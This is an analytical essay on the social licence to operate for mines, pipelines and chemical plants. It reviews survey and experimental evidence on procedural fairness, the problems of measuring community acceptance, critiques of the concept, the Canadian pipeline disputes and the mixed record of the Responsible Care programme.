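Whoever signs an agreement may also not speak for everyone it covers. In 2004 Tahera Diamond Corporation negotiated an agreement with the Kitikmeot Inuit organization, which represents Inuit across a region of Nunavut. *Social licence power imbalances and levels of consciousness* examines what followed in the hamlet of Cambridge Bay, where acceptance of the development was uneven and reflected unequal power over the decision. Many benefit agreements are secret, so one community can't learn from the terms another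 obtained, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promises. Some communities want the secrecy themselves, for instance to avoid advertising their land to other developers.

A complaint procedure gives residents a way to report harm without going to court or blocking a road. In a working procedure, the company records and investigates each complaint, replies by a set date and fixes the cause if the complaint is justified. For example, complaints to the pulp mill fell sharply after it installed its odor system. But complaints can also fall because nobody answers them, or because residents work for the company and fear for their jobs. The company also normally judges complaints against itself, which is tolerable for a broken fence but much less so for a poisoned well. An outside reviewer would help in a case like the well, provided that the company has to act on the reviewer's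 findings.

Shared monitoring checks for harms that residents can't see or smell. Residents and company staff might take water samples together, send them to a laboratory that both sides accept, and publish the results. This could work better than a company's own report because, according to Stuart and colleagues' review of how individuals come to judge a project, people tend to believe sources that are close to them or that they consider unbiased, and they rely more on personal experience than on gossip. A farmer who helps take the samples has some personal experience of the testing and gets the results from a source she may consider unbiased. Shared monitoring fails if the company alone chooses where to sample and which substances to test for, because a clean result for copper doesn't reassure someone worried about arsenic. It also fails if nobody has agreed in advance what the company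 must do about a bad result.

### Does fair treatment raise acceptance?

All four tools are supposed to improve procedural fairness, which is whether people think they were heard and treated fairly in a decision. The theory comes from psychology. Kleene (2020), in *On granting a social license to operate*, cites earlier research in which people were more willing to accept a bad outcome if they had a voice in the decision or were given reasons they could understand.

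Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, tested the idea in an Australian mining region. Their study was longitudinal, meaning they collected data over time instead of surveying people once. They used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each attitude predicts the next in a proposed chain. The strength of each link is a coefficient, usually between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship. Researchers multiply the coefficients along an indirect route to find its strength. For example, if fairness predicted trust at 0.5 and trust predicted acceptance at 0.6 (invented numbers), the indirect effect of fairness on acceptance would be 0.3.

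Moffat and Zhang found that trust in the company linked residents' experiences of a mine to their acceptance of it. Residents who thought company staff treated them fairly, and who described their contact with staff as good, trusted the company more and were more willing to accept the mine. Harm to social infrastructure, such as local services, lowered acceptance by reducing that trust, and Kleene notes that its direct effect was small. On this account, when a mine's workforce crowds the local clinic, residents turn against the mine largely because they trust the company less. Kleene's summary attributes the effect of contact to its amount rather than its quality, but Moffat and Zhang themselves report an effect of quality. The difference matters to a manager deciding whether to meet residents more often or to improve the meetings.

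Kleene tested the same model with a survey of 403 people living near a mine in southern Portugal and reports that the results held there. She also criticized Moffat and Zhang's original measures for putting good and bad impacts on a single scale, since a resident can welcome a new road and resent higher rents at the same time. When she separated the two, the good impacts had more influence on acceptance than the bad ones.

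Her replication has weaknesses of its own. She used data from a single round of interviews in 2017, gathered for a consultancy project, so she could not repeat the longitudinal part of the design. The three questions on fairness had a reliability of only 0.54, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. She also used a looser significance threshold than usual. Approval of the mine averaged 8.18 out of 10, so the survey included few opponents. About half the respondents said the company had never contacted them, yet the average rating for the quality of contact was 7.98. Unless those respondents skipped that question, many of them must have been rating their general impression of the company.

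This is a problem for the whole field, because the surveys depend on people judging fairness, trust and acceptance separately. Someone who likes a company may give it high marks on all three.

Larger surveys have found similar patterns at the national level. Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile for *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*. In all three countries, people accepted mining more readily if they thought that the industry treated the public fairly, that the benefits were fairly shared and that the rules governing the industry worked. Each of these beliefs predicted acceptance directly and through trust, but their relative importance differed by country. CSIRO's *Chinese attitudes towards mining*, from the same research program, emphasizes the sharing of benefits. A company that brings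 a successful program from Queensland to Chile may therefore be addressing concerns that matter less there.

The most recent Australian survey in this program had 6,448 respondents. *Australian attitudes toward mining* (Moffat, McCrea and colleagues, 2024) found that procedural fairness was the strongest predictor of trust in the industry, followed by confidence in government and regulation. Confidence that local communities could hold mining companies to account came third, after not being a significant predictor in 2014 or 2017. Average trust rose from 2.8 to 3.1 out of 5 over the decade.

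Between 2014 and 2024, Australians' agreement that the mining industry listens to and respects community opinions rose from 3.8 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while their agreement that people have opportunities to take part in decisions about mining stayed at 4.1. If feeling more listened to is enough to raise trust, even without more of a say, companies have less reason to share decisions.

The researchers changed their definition of mining in 2024, which could have raised the scores by itself. To check, they gave 325 respondents the old definition and found no significant difference. With a group of that size, they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the rise in trust. Voconiq, which ran the survey for the national science agency CSIRO, sells community research to industry and has a commercial interest in the finding that engagement builds trust.

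Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate*, combined ten studies published between 2008 and 2022. Communities that saw the process as fair were significantly more accepting of resource projects. The strength of this relationship differed between developed and developing countries, but not significantly between mining and other industries. Ten studies are very few for such comparisons, so the lack of a significant difference between industries is weak evidence that they are alike. Combining the studies also can't correct a flaw they share.

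Most of this evidence is correlational, which is its main flaw. Fair treatment may lead people to accept a mine, but people who already like the mine may also judge its staff more kindly. A third factor could also produce both attitudes. For example, a resident whose son works at the mine has a reason to accept it, and probably also knows someone there who returns her calls. A longitudinal study can show which attitude came first, which makes the reverse explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a third factor such as the son's job. Surveys of this kind also measure only how fair people think a company was, so they can't show whether it changed its plans or just hired friendlier staff.

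An experiment can get around some of these difficulties. CSIRO (2019) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 1,221 residents of regional Australia to read different versions of a letter from a fictitious mining company. The versions varied in the information they gave and the type of industry. Participants then rated the company's fairness, their trust in it and their acceptance of the project. Because assignment was random, earlier opinions are unlikely to explain differences between the groups. But participants faced no risk from a fictitious mine, and a letter is a small part of how a real company treats its neighbors over 20 years.

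Together, these studies make it likely that fair treatment raises acceptance, since the same relationship appears in several countries and has a plausible psychological explanation. They are much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. A company can't use a national survey of attitudes to find out how much acceptance it would gain from a better complaint procedure.

### From two dozen statements to twelve

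Boutilier and Thomson wanted a measure of the license itself that a company could use at a particular site. *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* describes how they returned to the Bolivian mine whose history had inspired the pyramid and asked representatives of the groups around it to rate their agreement with about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. The total score matched what the same people said aloud about supporting or opposing the mine, which suggests that it did measure the license.

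The parts of the score did not work as well. The levels of the pyramid are cumulative, so a group that trusts a company should also find it credible and legitimate. Boutilier and Thomson had written a set of statements for each level, but the answers did not fit this pattern. They spent three years revising the statements in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico, then took a 15-statement version back to the original mine.

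This time Boutilier and Thomson used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If nearly everyone who agrees that a company keeps its word also agrees that it listens, the two statements probably reflect one underlying attitude. The analysis produced four such groups. They followed a cumulative order, but not quite the one in the pyramid, so Boutilier and Thomson modified the model. That was reasonable, but the new model fits better partly because they adjusted it to match these results. A test at mines whose data were not used in the revision would be more convincing.

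Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, shortened the list further. He collected answers from people affected by mining and infrastructure projects in several countries and repeated the factor analysis, dropping statements until he had a core of 12 that people answered very consistently. A short list is easier to use, and the consistency suggests that the 12 statements measure one thing. But that is hard to reconcile with the pyramid, which has three separate thresholds. A single score can rank groups, but it can't show whether credibility really comes before trust, and somebody still has to decide what score separates acceptance from approval.

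Boutilier checked the 12 statements by comparing the scores with judgments of the social license that researchers had made by other means, and by considering whether the scores helped to produce strategies that reduced the social and political risks to projects. The second check tests usefulness to the company, so a scale could pass it by helping managers identify which opponents to win over and which they could safely ignore.

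### How an average hides a refusal

Suppose a company surveys the 100 adults who live near its mine. Eighty live in the town, where the mine provides jobs, and their average score is 4.2 out of 5. The other 20 farm downstream, where the water has turned cloudy, and their average is 1.5. The overall mean is (80 × 4.2 + 20 × 1.5) ÷ 100 = 3.66. This is above the scale's midpoint of 3, so the community appears to accept the mine, even though the people with the most to lose reject it.

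| How the company summarizes the survey | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Average of all 100 people | 3.66 |
| Average of the two groups, counted equally | 2.85 |
| Score of the least favorable group | 1.5 |

The answers are the same in every row, but the first score is above the midpoint and the other two are below it. The first score can also rise without any improvement in the farmers' situation. If the company builds a sports hall and the town's average rises to 4.5, the overall mean becomes 3.9. If the company saves money by interviewing only ten people at random, there is about a one in ten chance that none of them will be a farmer.

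Statistics can't settle which row is right. In a vote like the one in Esquel, each adult would count equally and the town would win. Someone who sees the social license as a right of affected people would say the town can't consent to the loss of the farmers' water. Stuart and colleagues report that researchers still disagree on how to weigh conflicting groups, and on how much agreement a project needs within and between them. Managers also have a practical reason to look at the lowest score, because 20 angry farmers can block a road.

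Real communities have more divisions than this one. Taylor observes in *Fragmented Voices, Unified Principles* that writers often treat a community as uniform, but his own research found remarkable diversity among the individuals and groups within it. A survey that reports separate scores for townspeople and farmers could still miss a split between landowners and tenants, or between men and women.

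The larger the population surveyed, the more easily an average can hide the views of the people most affected. Polls show broad public support for wind power, but people who live near a proposed wind farm are often less supportive. In the 2024 Australian mining survey, respondents who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander had more confidence in state governments than other respondents did (3.7 versus 2.9 out of 5). Four years earlier, Rio Tinto had relied on a state minister's consent when it blasted the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. The 3.7 figure may be accurate for the people who answered a national survey, most of them members of an online research panel, but it doesn't measure the views of the PKKP, the traditional owners of Juukan Gorge.

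### Should anyone measure a metaphor?

Vanclay opposes measurement partly because a social license changes all the time, so an assessment at a single moment misrepresents it. A score also makes it easier for a company to declare that it has a social license, which he thinks no company should do. A score of 3.66 summarizes what some people told an interviewer in a particular month, but when a company quotes it, it sounds like a fact about the company, much like its debt or its injury rate.

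He does not object to the pyramid's vocabulary. His reading list for IAIA explains the social license in terms of legitimacy, credibility and trust, as Thomson and Boutilier do. A researcher can discuss all three after long conversations in a village without scoring them.

Boutilier and Thomson have the opposite ambition. The conference paper *From Metaphor to Management Tool* (Boutilier, Black and Thomson, 2012) presents the social license as a way to stabilize the social and political environment for business. Their case for measuring it is stronger than this commercial aim might suggest, and part of it follows from Vanclay's own argument. If the absence of protest does not show acceptance, a company needs some other way to learn what quiet people think. Without a survey, managers will probably rely on whoever comes to meetings. A confidential questionnaire can reach a tenant who would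 never speak in front of her landlord, and a company that repeats it every year can see trust falling before anyone blocks a road. Repeating it also answers much of the complaint that a survey captures only a single moment.

A survey doesn't help where people are afraid to answer truthfully. In a town where the mine is the only large employer, residents may doubt that their answers will stay confidential, and a high score could then reflect the same fear that keeps them from protesting. Stuart and colleagues also argue that each method of measurement depends on one definition of the social license and may miss what other definitions include. A survey of approval, for example, can't establish free, prior and informed consent.

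Vanclay is right that no score can certify a social license. But trust and perceived fairness are attitudes that surveys can measure reasonably well if researchers ask every affected group, report each group's results separately and repeat the survey later. The results are useful to managers and, if published, to residents, because a score of 1.5 among the farmers would make it hard for a company to claim that the community supported it. However, a company that pays for a survey can usually decide whether residents see the results.

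## Does a social license give communities real power?

A mine's owner can keep digging even after a survey shows that the farmers downstream reject the mine. Some researchers therefore think a social license gives communities too little power, since the company decides what counts as acceptance and what to do without it. A group of Canadian lawyers and policy writers think the idea gives communities too much power, because a few opponents can invoke it to hold up a project that a regulator has approved after lawful hearings.

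### Risk to people and risk to projects

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that mining companies adopted the idea of a social license to protect themselves from opposition and keep the sector viable. They draw on a close reading of *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, which portrayed an industry that the public distrusted and opposition groups threatened. They credit the social license with drawing attention to social issues in an industry that had mostly discussed production. They say its main failure is that it offers no shared plan for development and no way to win back the communities that have lost confidence in mining.

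A company that thinks this way will judge a social problem by the trouble it could cause the company. *Differentiated social risk* (Kemp, Worden and Owen, 2016) criticizes the mining industry for treating risk to people and risk to projects as the same thing. The two can differ greatly. A manager who looks only at risk to the business would spend money on the pulp mill's plume, which was almost all water, and ignore diesel truck exhaust, which no protesters had singled out.

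A concession made out of self-interest can still help a community. Anglo American had a commercial reason to find another source of water for its Quellaveco mine, and the farmers still stood to benefit. But those farmers could threaten the whole project. A company that is managing its own risk will give much less to people who pose no threat to it.

In 2025, Glückler and Gutiérrez took the criticism further in *Social license to operate*. They cite a review of 378 publications, which found that most of the research deals with management models and methods of measurement. They argue that companies that treat the license as something they can secure alone tend to appease communities instead of engaging with them. Such a company surveys local concerns, then pays for something visible that will attract the media, but leaves pollution, unemployment and the division of wealth unchanged. One manager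 told them about companies that fund only education, even in places that need something else more. Engagement takes longer and costs more because the two sides have to keep talking until each comes to rely on the other.

This kind of spending is a form of legitimation, which is anything an organization does to be seen as legitimate, whether or not its conduct changes. Glückler and Gutiérrez think it also fails as risk management because it leaves the causes of conflict in place. One of their examples is Esquel, where officials told residents that the mine's environmental assessment was "too technical" for them, and the company later lost the project. But researchers are much more likely to notice appeasement when it fails. If a new clinic keeps a polluted village quiet for 30 years, the company has got what it wanted and there is no conflict to study. In that case, the argument for real engagement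 has to rest on what the company owes the villagers, since its own interests may not require it.

### Three reasons for silence

Glückler and Gutiérrez also explain why a village's silence may not mean it has accepted a project. Its people may be afraid, unaware of the harm, or dependent on the company.

Their main example of fear is Venezuela, where the government and Chevron signed contracts in 2022 that let the company expand its oil production. They did not consult the affected communities, and those communities did not demand a part in the talks. The government has used the police to suppress dissent and has restricted foreign funding for groups that defend political rights. Elections don't remove the problem. In Cesar, a mining region of Colombia, collusion between companies and paramilitary groups has been linked to murders, forced disappearances and the displacement of residents.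 A resident's absence from a protest there therefore doesn't show what she thinks of the mine.

Much of the early silence about Sydvaranger, an iron mine in northern Norway, came from ignorance of the harm. The mine had operated from 1910 to 1997, and when a new company reopened it in 2009, nobody in the surrounding communities resisted or asked for an environmental assessment. One resident recalled a short notice about restarting the old mine that didn't make clear that more waste would go into the fjord. The company soon sought to double production and began using chemicals without approval. The municipality resisted at first, then narrowly voted to approve the expansion. On Bangka Island in Indonesia, villagers at first accepted offshore tin dredging with little idea of what it would do. A quarter of its supporters admitted that they had simply followed the majority, so the level of support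 overstated how many people had made up their own minds.

Dependence is common in company towns. Gunningham and colleagues found pulp mills with poor environmental records that faced no local opposition because the mills supported their towns. Sydvaranger partly belongs in this group. Some residents later said they had been "asleep," and came to think that local and central government mainly wanted to protect the jobs.

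Glückler and Gutiérrez concede that dependence is harder to classify than the other two, since nobody has deceived or threatened the residents and the company usually meets their expectations. A worker who knows about the dust and takes the job anyway has made a decision, even if she had few other options. An outsider who says her town hasn't really accepted the mine is overruling her. A better objection to treating dependence as acceptance is that long dependence lowers what people expect. The company could then score highly on a survey of whether it meets residents' expectations, even if they have stopped expecting anything except wages.

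### Permission for what?

Companies usually ask communities on what terms a project should go ahead. Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023) object in *Social Licence to Operate* that communities aren't asked whether it should go ahead at all. They see the social license as a continuation of colonial thinking, in which outsiders assume they will extract a region's minerals and only need to win over the people who live there, many of them Indigenous, Black or brown. Discussions about jobs, water and compensation offer little to a community that wants no mine. They write that opposition may get a company to adjust or even cancel one project, while extraction continues elsewhere.

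To trace the idea's origins, they reviewed nine influential works, seven of them peer-reviewed, and looked for ties between the writers and industry. They found that some of the people who developed the concept had worked closely with companies or kept in contact with them. This supports their account of the idea's origins, but it is weaker support for their larger claim that the idea curtails dissent, because nine texts can't show what people in mining districts have stopped demanding. Esquel is a difficult case for their argument, since the local vote there was not legally binding and still led the province to ban open-pit mining.

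Their critique identifies a gap, though. If a person opposes all new coal mines because of climate change, a company doesn't address that objection by discussing the dust from one mine.

### Acceptance and consent

Murrey and colleagues also point out that writers on the social license speak of "acceptance" and "approval" rather than consent. Policy Innovations' *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* (2008) had already observed that corporations usually meant only "some kind of approval" by a social license. Free, prior and informed consent is a more definite standard, and it differs from a social license in who may refuse and when. Nigel Bankes, a Canadian law professor, sets out several of the differences in a 2015 post, *The Social Licence to Operate*, and compares both ideas with Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples.

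| | Social license | Free, prior and informed consent | Canada's duty to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | Anyone the project affects | Indigenous peoples | Indigenous peoples may object |
| Who has to ask | The company, with or without the state | The state | The state |
| When | Throughout the life of the project | Before it goes ahead | Before the state decides |
| Legal effect of a refusal | None of its own | Depends on national law | Not a veto, but courts can enforce the duty |

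Withholding consent often has less legal effect than the word suggests. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets out the standard, but it does not bind the countries that endorse it. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization binds countries that ratify it, as Chile did in 2008, but it mainly requires governments to consult with the aim of reaching agreement and gives no general right to refuse. Canada's duty to consult is part of its constitution, but in 2015 Bankes cited the Supreme Court for the view that it is not a veto. A 2021 federal law commits Canada to aligning its laws with the UN declaration, which may eventually strengthen the duty.

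Indigenous consent is sought before a company has spent its money, when a refusal is most likely to succeed. But a farming village with no Indigenous residents has no claim to it, and consent given before a project starts doesn't help people who learn of a new danger later, as the residents near Sydvaranger did. A social license covers both situations, at least in theory, because anyone affected can withdraw acceptance at any time.

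Consent also demands more of companies. Owen and Kemp warn in *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry* that it raised the requirements while many mining companies were still struggling with the basics of social responsibility. A company has to understand how a community makes decisions before it can tell whether the community has consented. Some critics reject consent procedures too. Murrey and colleagues cite researchers who regard them as another way to impose a colonial order, because a community that follows the official steps can end up lending its authority to a project it never wanted. That could happen where the state has already decided to proceed, but the objection is less convincing where the community can stop the project by refusing consent.

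### The Canadian pipeline disputes

Canadian critics make the opposite complaint. CFJC Today points out that Cooney was talking about mines in developing countries when he popularized the phrase. But by the 2010s, opponents of oil and gas pipelines were using it in Canada, which has well-funded regulators, public hearings, and courts that review the regulators' decisions.

In *Inside Policy* (2014), the magazine of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, managing director Brian Lee Crowley asked where a company should apply for a social license, which form it should use, who would decide and how it could appeal. He argued that because these questions have no answers, a project's most determined opponents can always claim that it has no license, and that "opponents' permission" would be a better name.

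Crowley contrasted this with the National Energy Board, which regulated Canada's pipelines at the time. The board heard evidence and asked what a reasonable person who knew all the facts would conclude. Legislators accountable to voters wrote its rules, and courts could review its work. It attached 209 conditions when it approved Northern Gateway, a pipeline to the Pacific coast. Crowley accepts protests, lawsuits and threats to vote a government out, but he objects when people dismiss a lawful decision because it went against them. His example is Burnaby, British Columbia, which refused to cooperate with the approval process for Kinder Morgan's pipeline expansion, although the city had no jurisdiction over the matter.

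Crowley's reasonable person bears none of the local risk, and can easily conclude that a pipeline is worth a chance of an oil spill in someone else's harbor. Survey averages have the same weakness. Crowley answers that regulators should impose high environmental standards and make those who benefit compensate those who lose. That is a good answer where money can make up for the loss, but it would not have satisfied the PKKP at Juukan Gorge.

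Dwight Newman, a law professor writing in the same issue, blamed much of the confusion on the word "cannot." When a consultant says that a company cannot operate without a social license, the consultant is predicting that blockades or hostile new laws will stop it. Activists turn this into a rule that the company has no right to operate without one. If a blockade is violent, Newman argued, the rule in effect treats the violence as legitimate.

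Newman was especially worried about Indigenous communities that want development. Chevron had signed agreements with 15 of the 16 First Nations along the route of its Pacific Trail gas pipeline, a planned 480-kilometer line across British Columbia. Part of the sixteenth, the Wet'suwet'en, also supported the pipeline, but the Unist'ot'en clan refused and set up protest camps. Newman asked whether those camps should override 15 negotiated agreements. A First Nation can agree to a pipeline on its own land but not on its neighbor's, so the number of agreements doesn't settle the question. However, a pipeline with a gap in it is useless, so the clan's refusal would deprive the other 15 nations of the benefits they had negotiated.

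Colton, Corscadden and colleagues (2016) warn in *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada* that a group with the power to obstruct a project can extract payments out of proportion to the harm it suffers, which economists call a holdout problem. Suppose a pipeline would cost a landowner $50,000, and he can hold up construction for a week at $2 million a day. The company would save money by paying him anything less than $14 million. Colton and colleagues add that the uncertainty this creates discourages investment or leads investors to demand higher returns. The Energy Council of Canada helped fund the paper, as it discloses, but the logic holds regardless. People with good reasons to object can use the same kind of leverage, as the farmers at Quellaveco did to protect their water. Telling a fair demand from an excessive one requires working out how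 large the harm would be.

### A political fact or a legal claim?

Defenders reply that the social license describes a political fact and makes no legal claim. Newman himself accepts the idea in this descriptive sense.

Bankes agrees that the social license lies outside the law, but he thinks its wording causes some of the trouble. He distinguishes rules, which dictate a result, from principles, which count in favor of one. "No project without a social license" has the form of a rule, so it sounds stricter than Canada's constitutional duty to consult, even though it has no legal force. He would prefer to treat community support as a principle that officials must weigh. He also shares some of Crowley's concern, writing that if everyone harmed by a project could veto it, society could not build the roads, hospitals and power lines it needs. But he thinks Indigenous peoples should have the right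 to withhold consent in some cases.

Later events don't suggest that the pipelines' opponents had a veto. In 2016, the Federal Court of Appeal overturned Northern Gateway's approval because the government had not properly consulted First Nations, and the cabinet then rejected the project. Its opponents thus won through the kind of legal process that Crowley recommends. The Kinder Morgan expansion, which Burnaby fought for years, opened in 2024 after the federal government bought the pipeline.

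The reply fails when officials themselves use the social license as a test. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Licence to kill* reports a developer's accusation that the Quebec government stopped a fully approved project because it lacked a "social licence." If the accusation is accurate, the state enforced an unwritten requirement, and Crowley's questions about forms and appeals apply in full. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, some local laws and international standards now include the concept. Legislators who write it into law can at least specify who decides and how to appeal.

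Companies also benefit from the vagueness. The University of Melbourne's *Social licence and unconventional gas* reports that at Narrabri in New South Wales, the local council said the gas company Santos had earned its social license, while an independent member of parliament said it had not. Bankes describes how such a claim can even reduce public scrutiny. When an oil sands company in Alberta reaches an agreement with an affected First Nation, officials may cancel a scheduled hearing because nobody else has the right to insist on one. The private agreement then replaces the open process that Crowley defends.

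Bankes would rather narrow the gap between legal and social acceptance. He suggests letting more people take part in hearings, planning for whole regions instead of single projects, and giving reasons for decisions. He also thinks the public needs somewhere to debate climate policy, since a hearing on one pipeline may not be the place for it. Such a forum would partly answer Murrey and colleagues, because people could argue there about whether to extract oil at all.

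### Can a refusal change the project?

In *Comparing reflexive and assertive approaches to social licence and social impact assessment*, Parsons and Luke (2021) defend the idea of a social license by distinguishing two ways of using it. They studied proposals for a coal mine and a coal-seam gas project in New South Wales. In the assertive approach, a company selects or distorts data to argue that the community approves. In the reflexive approach, researchers use sound methods, include everyone affected and publish their findings whether or not they suit the company. Vanclay agrees that the idea can empower communities when people use it reflexively, and he thinks it gives project staff a reason to consider local views.

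Parsons and Luke found that the reflexive approach is more likely to prevail when researchers are professionally independent, have good guidance and work under a supportive regulator. Two cases can't establish this firmly, and Parsons worked for the state's planning department, but it fits the evidence from the pulp mills, where neighbors got many of their results through regulators and courts. The finding also suggests that the phrase "social license" does little for a community by itself. Vanclay and Hanna (2019), in *Conceptualizing Company Response to Community Protest*, say that a company seeking a license should have effective community engagement, impact assessment and management, and complaint procedures that respect human rights. These are worth having, but a company could adopt all of them without changing its plans.

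The most useful test is whether a community's refusal can change the project. Glückler and Gutiérrez describe a case that nearly passes, from the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat in Chile. In 2009 Rockwood Lithium applied to modify its evaporation ponds and expand production there, at first seeking only a permit. Chile's environmental agency rejected the application in 2011 because the company had not involved local communities and its plans to limit the damage were inadequate. The Indigenous community of Toconao had complained that it would gain little from the project and had no part in monitoring the water.

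Rockwood appealed, and in 2012 it opened talks with the council that represents the area's Indigenous communities. In 2014 the agency found the company's revised assessment insufficient, and the company had to try again. In 2016, seven years after applying, it received its permit and signed an agreement with the council. The agreement lasts as long as the company operates on the salt flat and provides annual payments near the top of the range for Indigenous peoples worldwide. It also set up a permanent working group and gave the communities a team of environmental professionals to help them monitor the company.

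Glückler and Gutiérrez did no fieldwork on the case and can't confirm that the agreement helped secure the permit. The changes they describe concern safeguards, monitoring and money, and it isn't clear that Rockwood gave up any of the lithium it wanted. Still, the company had planned to proceed without the communities and ended up giving them a permanent role in overseeing its work.

For a social license to be real, people need to hear about the risks before the design is final and be able to object without losing their jobs or their safety. The company should also be able to name something it changed or gave up because they said no. Rockwood could do that by 2016, although it began talking to the communities only after a government agency had turned it down. A refusal doesn't have to succeed every time, since that would give every affected landowner the veto that Bankes fears.

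## Do safety documents win public acceptance for hazardous industries?

People can refuse a project for good reasons only if they know its risks, and the main account of those risks is usually written by the company that wants to build it. In a hazardous industry, that account may be a safety case, which contains the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, or something less detailed, such as a public promise to follow a code of practice.

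Regulators are better equipped than residents to evaluate safety documents. A regulator employs engineers who can check the calculations, and it can demand more tests or withhold a license. A resident has no laboratory and may have little time, and officials may call the document too technical for her, as they did at Esquel. She mostly has to judge the people who wrote it and the officials who checked it. If residents do judge the author, a stronger safety case should persuade a regulator but do little to persuade neighbors who distrust the company. The evidence from mining, chemicals and nuclear waste mostly fits this, though none of it directly tests whether reading a safety case changes a resident's mind.

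### A letter from an invented mine

An Australian experiment in which 1,221 people read letters from a fictitious mining company comes closest to testing whether safety documents win public acceptance. *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects* (McCrea, Walton and Measham, 2018), a report commissioned by the Australian government, describes what the four letters contained and how readers responded.

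The basic letter described the mine and invited the reader to an information session. A second version added a forecast of 200 to 400 local jobs, credited to independent research. A third instead added information about governance and engagement. It described the state's environmental rules and penalties, invited comments on the company's environmental plan, and promised a committee of nine people, five of them from the community. The fourth combined the content of the other three. The researchers also varied what the company wanted to extract (iron ore, coal, technology metals or coal seam gas), but this did not significantly change how people responded.

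| Average score out of 7 | Without governance and engagement information | With it | Without jobs information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Acceptance of the mine | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The governance and engagement information significantly improved all three scores, while the jobs information had no significant effect on any of them. This doesn't quite prove that governance and engagement information works better, because acceptance rose by about 0.2 points with it and 0.1 points with the jobs information, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

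Neither kind of information changed how much harm people expected from the mine, such as dust, noise and damage to nature or health. But readers of the governance letter trusted the company a little more and were a little more willing to accept the mine. They seem to have responded to how the company proposed to treat them, which fits the earlier survey evidence on procedural fairness.

What the company wrote had only small effects on acceptance. The resource and the location mattered more. Acceptance differed by about 0.5 points between iron ore and coal seam gas, and by about 0.6 between Western Australia and New South Wales. The letter also combined penalties, a chance to comment and seats on the committee, so the results don't show which of these readers liked. It was longer than the basic letter too, though McCrea and colleagues doubt that length explains the result.

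The researchers tested promises made in a letter from the invented company, which never had to keep them. A real company could send the same letter, gain the same fraction of a point and then ignore its committee. The researchers did not test information about how a company would prevent or limit harm, which is the main content of a safety case, but they recommended it for further research.

### Responsible Care

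A real chemical plant's promises are easier to check, because American law requires plants to report what they release. The industry badly needed to reassure the public in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls also suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful firm could lose its reputation because of an accident at a careless one.

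In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical trade association, adopted the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of the program in 45 countries by 2000. Trade associations do not usually regulate their own members. Jennifer Nash observes that environmental codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Residents may therefore learn more from a published code about an industry's reputation than about the safety of a nearby plant.

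The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

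*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than nonmembers. It used federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The chemicals vary enormously in how poisonous they are, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report instead of adding up raw tonnage. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and a plant that released more than this was dirty for its kind. They then compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

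Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to belong to the program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at the same rate. The industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore accurately report falling pollution while doing no better than competitors that had made no such commitment.

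The evidence that members were slower is weaker than the evidence that they were no faster. The slower result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method relies on changes that occur when companies join or leave, and few did either, so it had little data to use. Members may also have counted their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study shows that residents would have been wrong, on average, to take membership as a sign of a cleaner plant. It can't show whether the program increased public acceptance, because it measured pollution rather than public opinion.

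King and Lenox thought outside verification might fix this, and the program was already moving that way. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the program's vice president said a new management system had replaced the old codes, alongside a mandatory security program with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research for helping the program achieve its promise.

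Later studies give little support to the idea that third-party certification reduces emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, uses data on 1,136 facilities to compare changes at members' plants with changes at other plants over the same years. It reports no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Either study could have missed a small benefit. A likely explanation is that auditors certify that a company has management procedures, and a company can follow those procedures without releasing less pollution.

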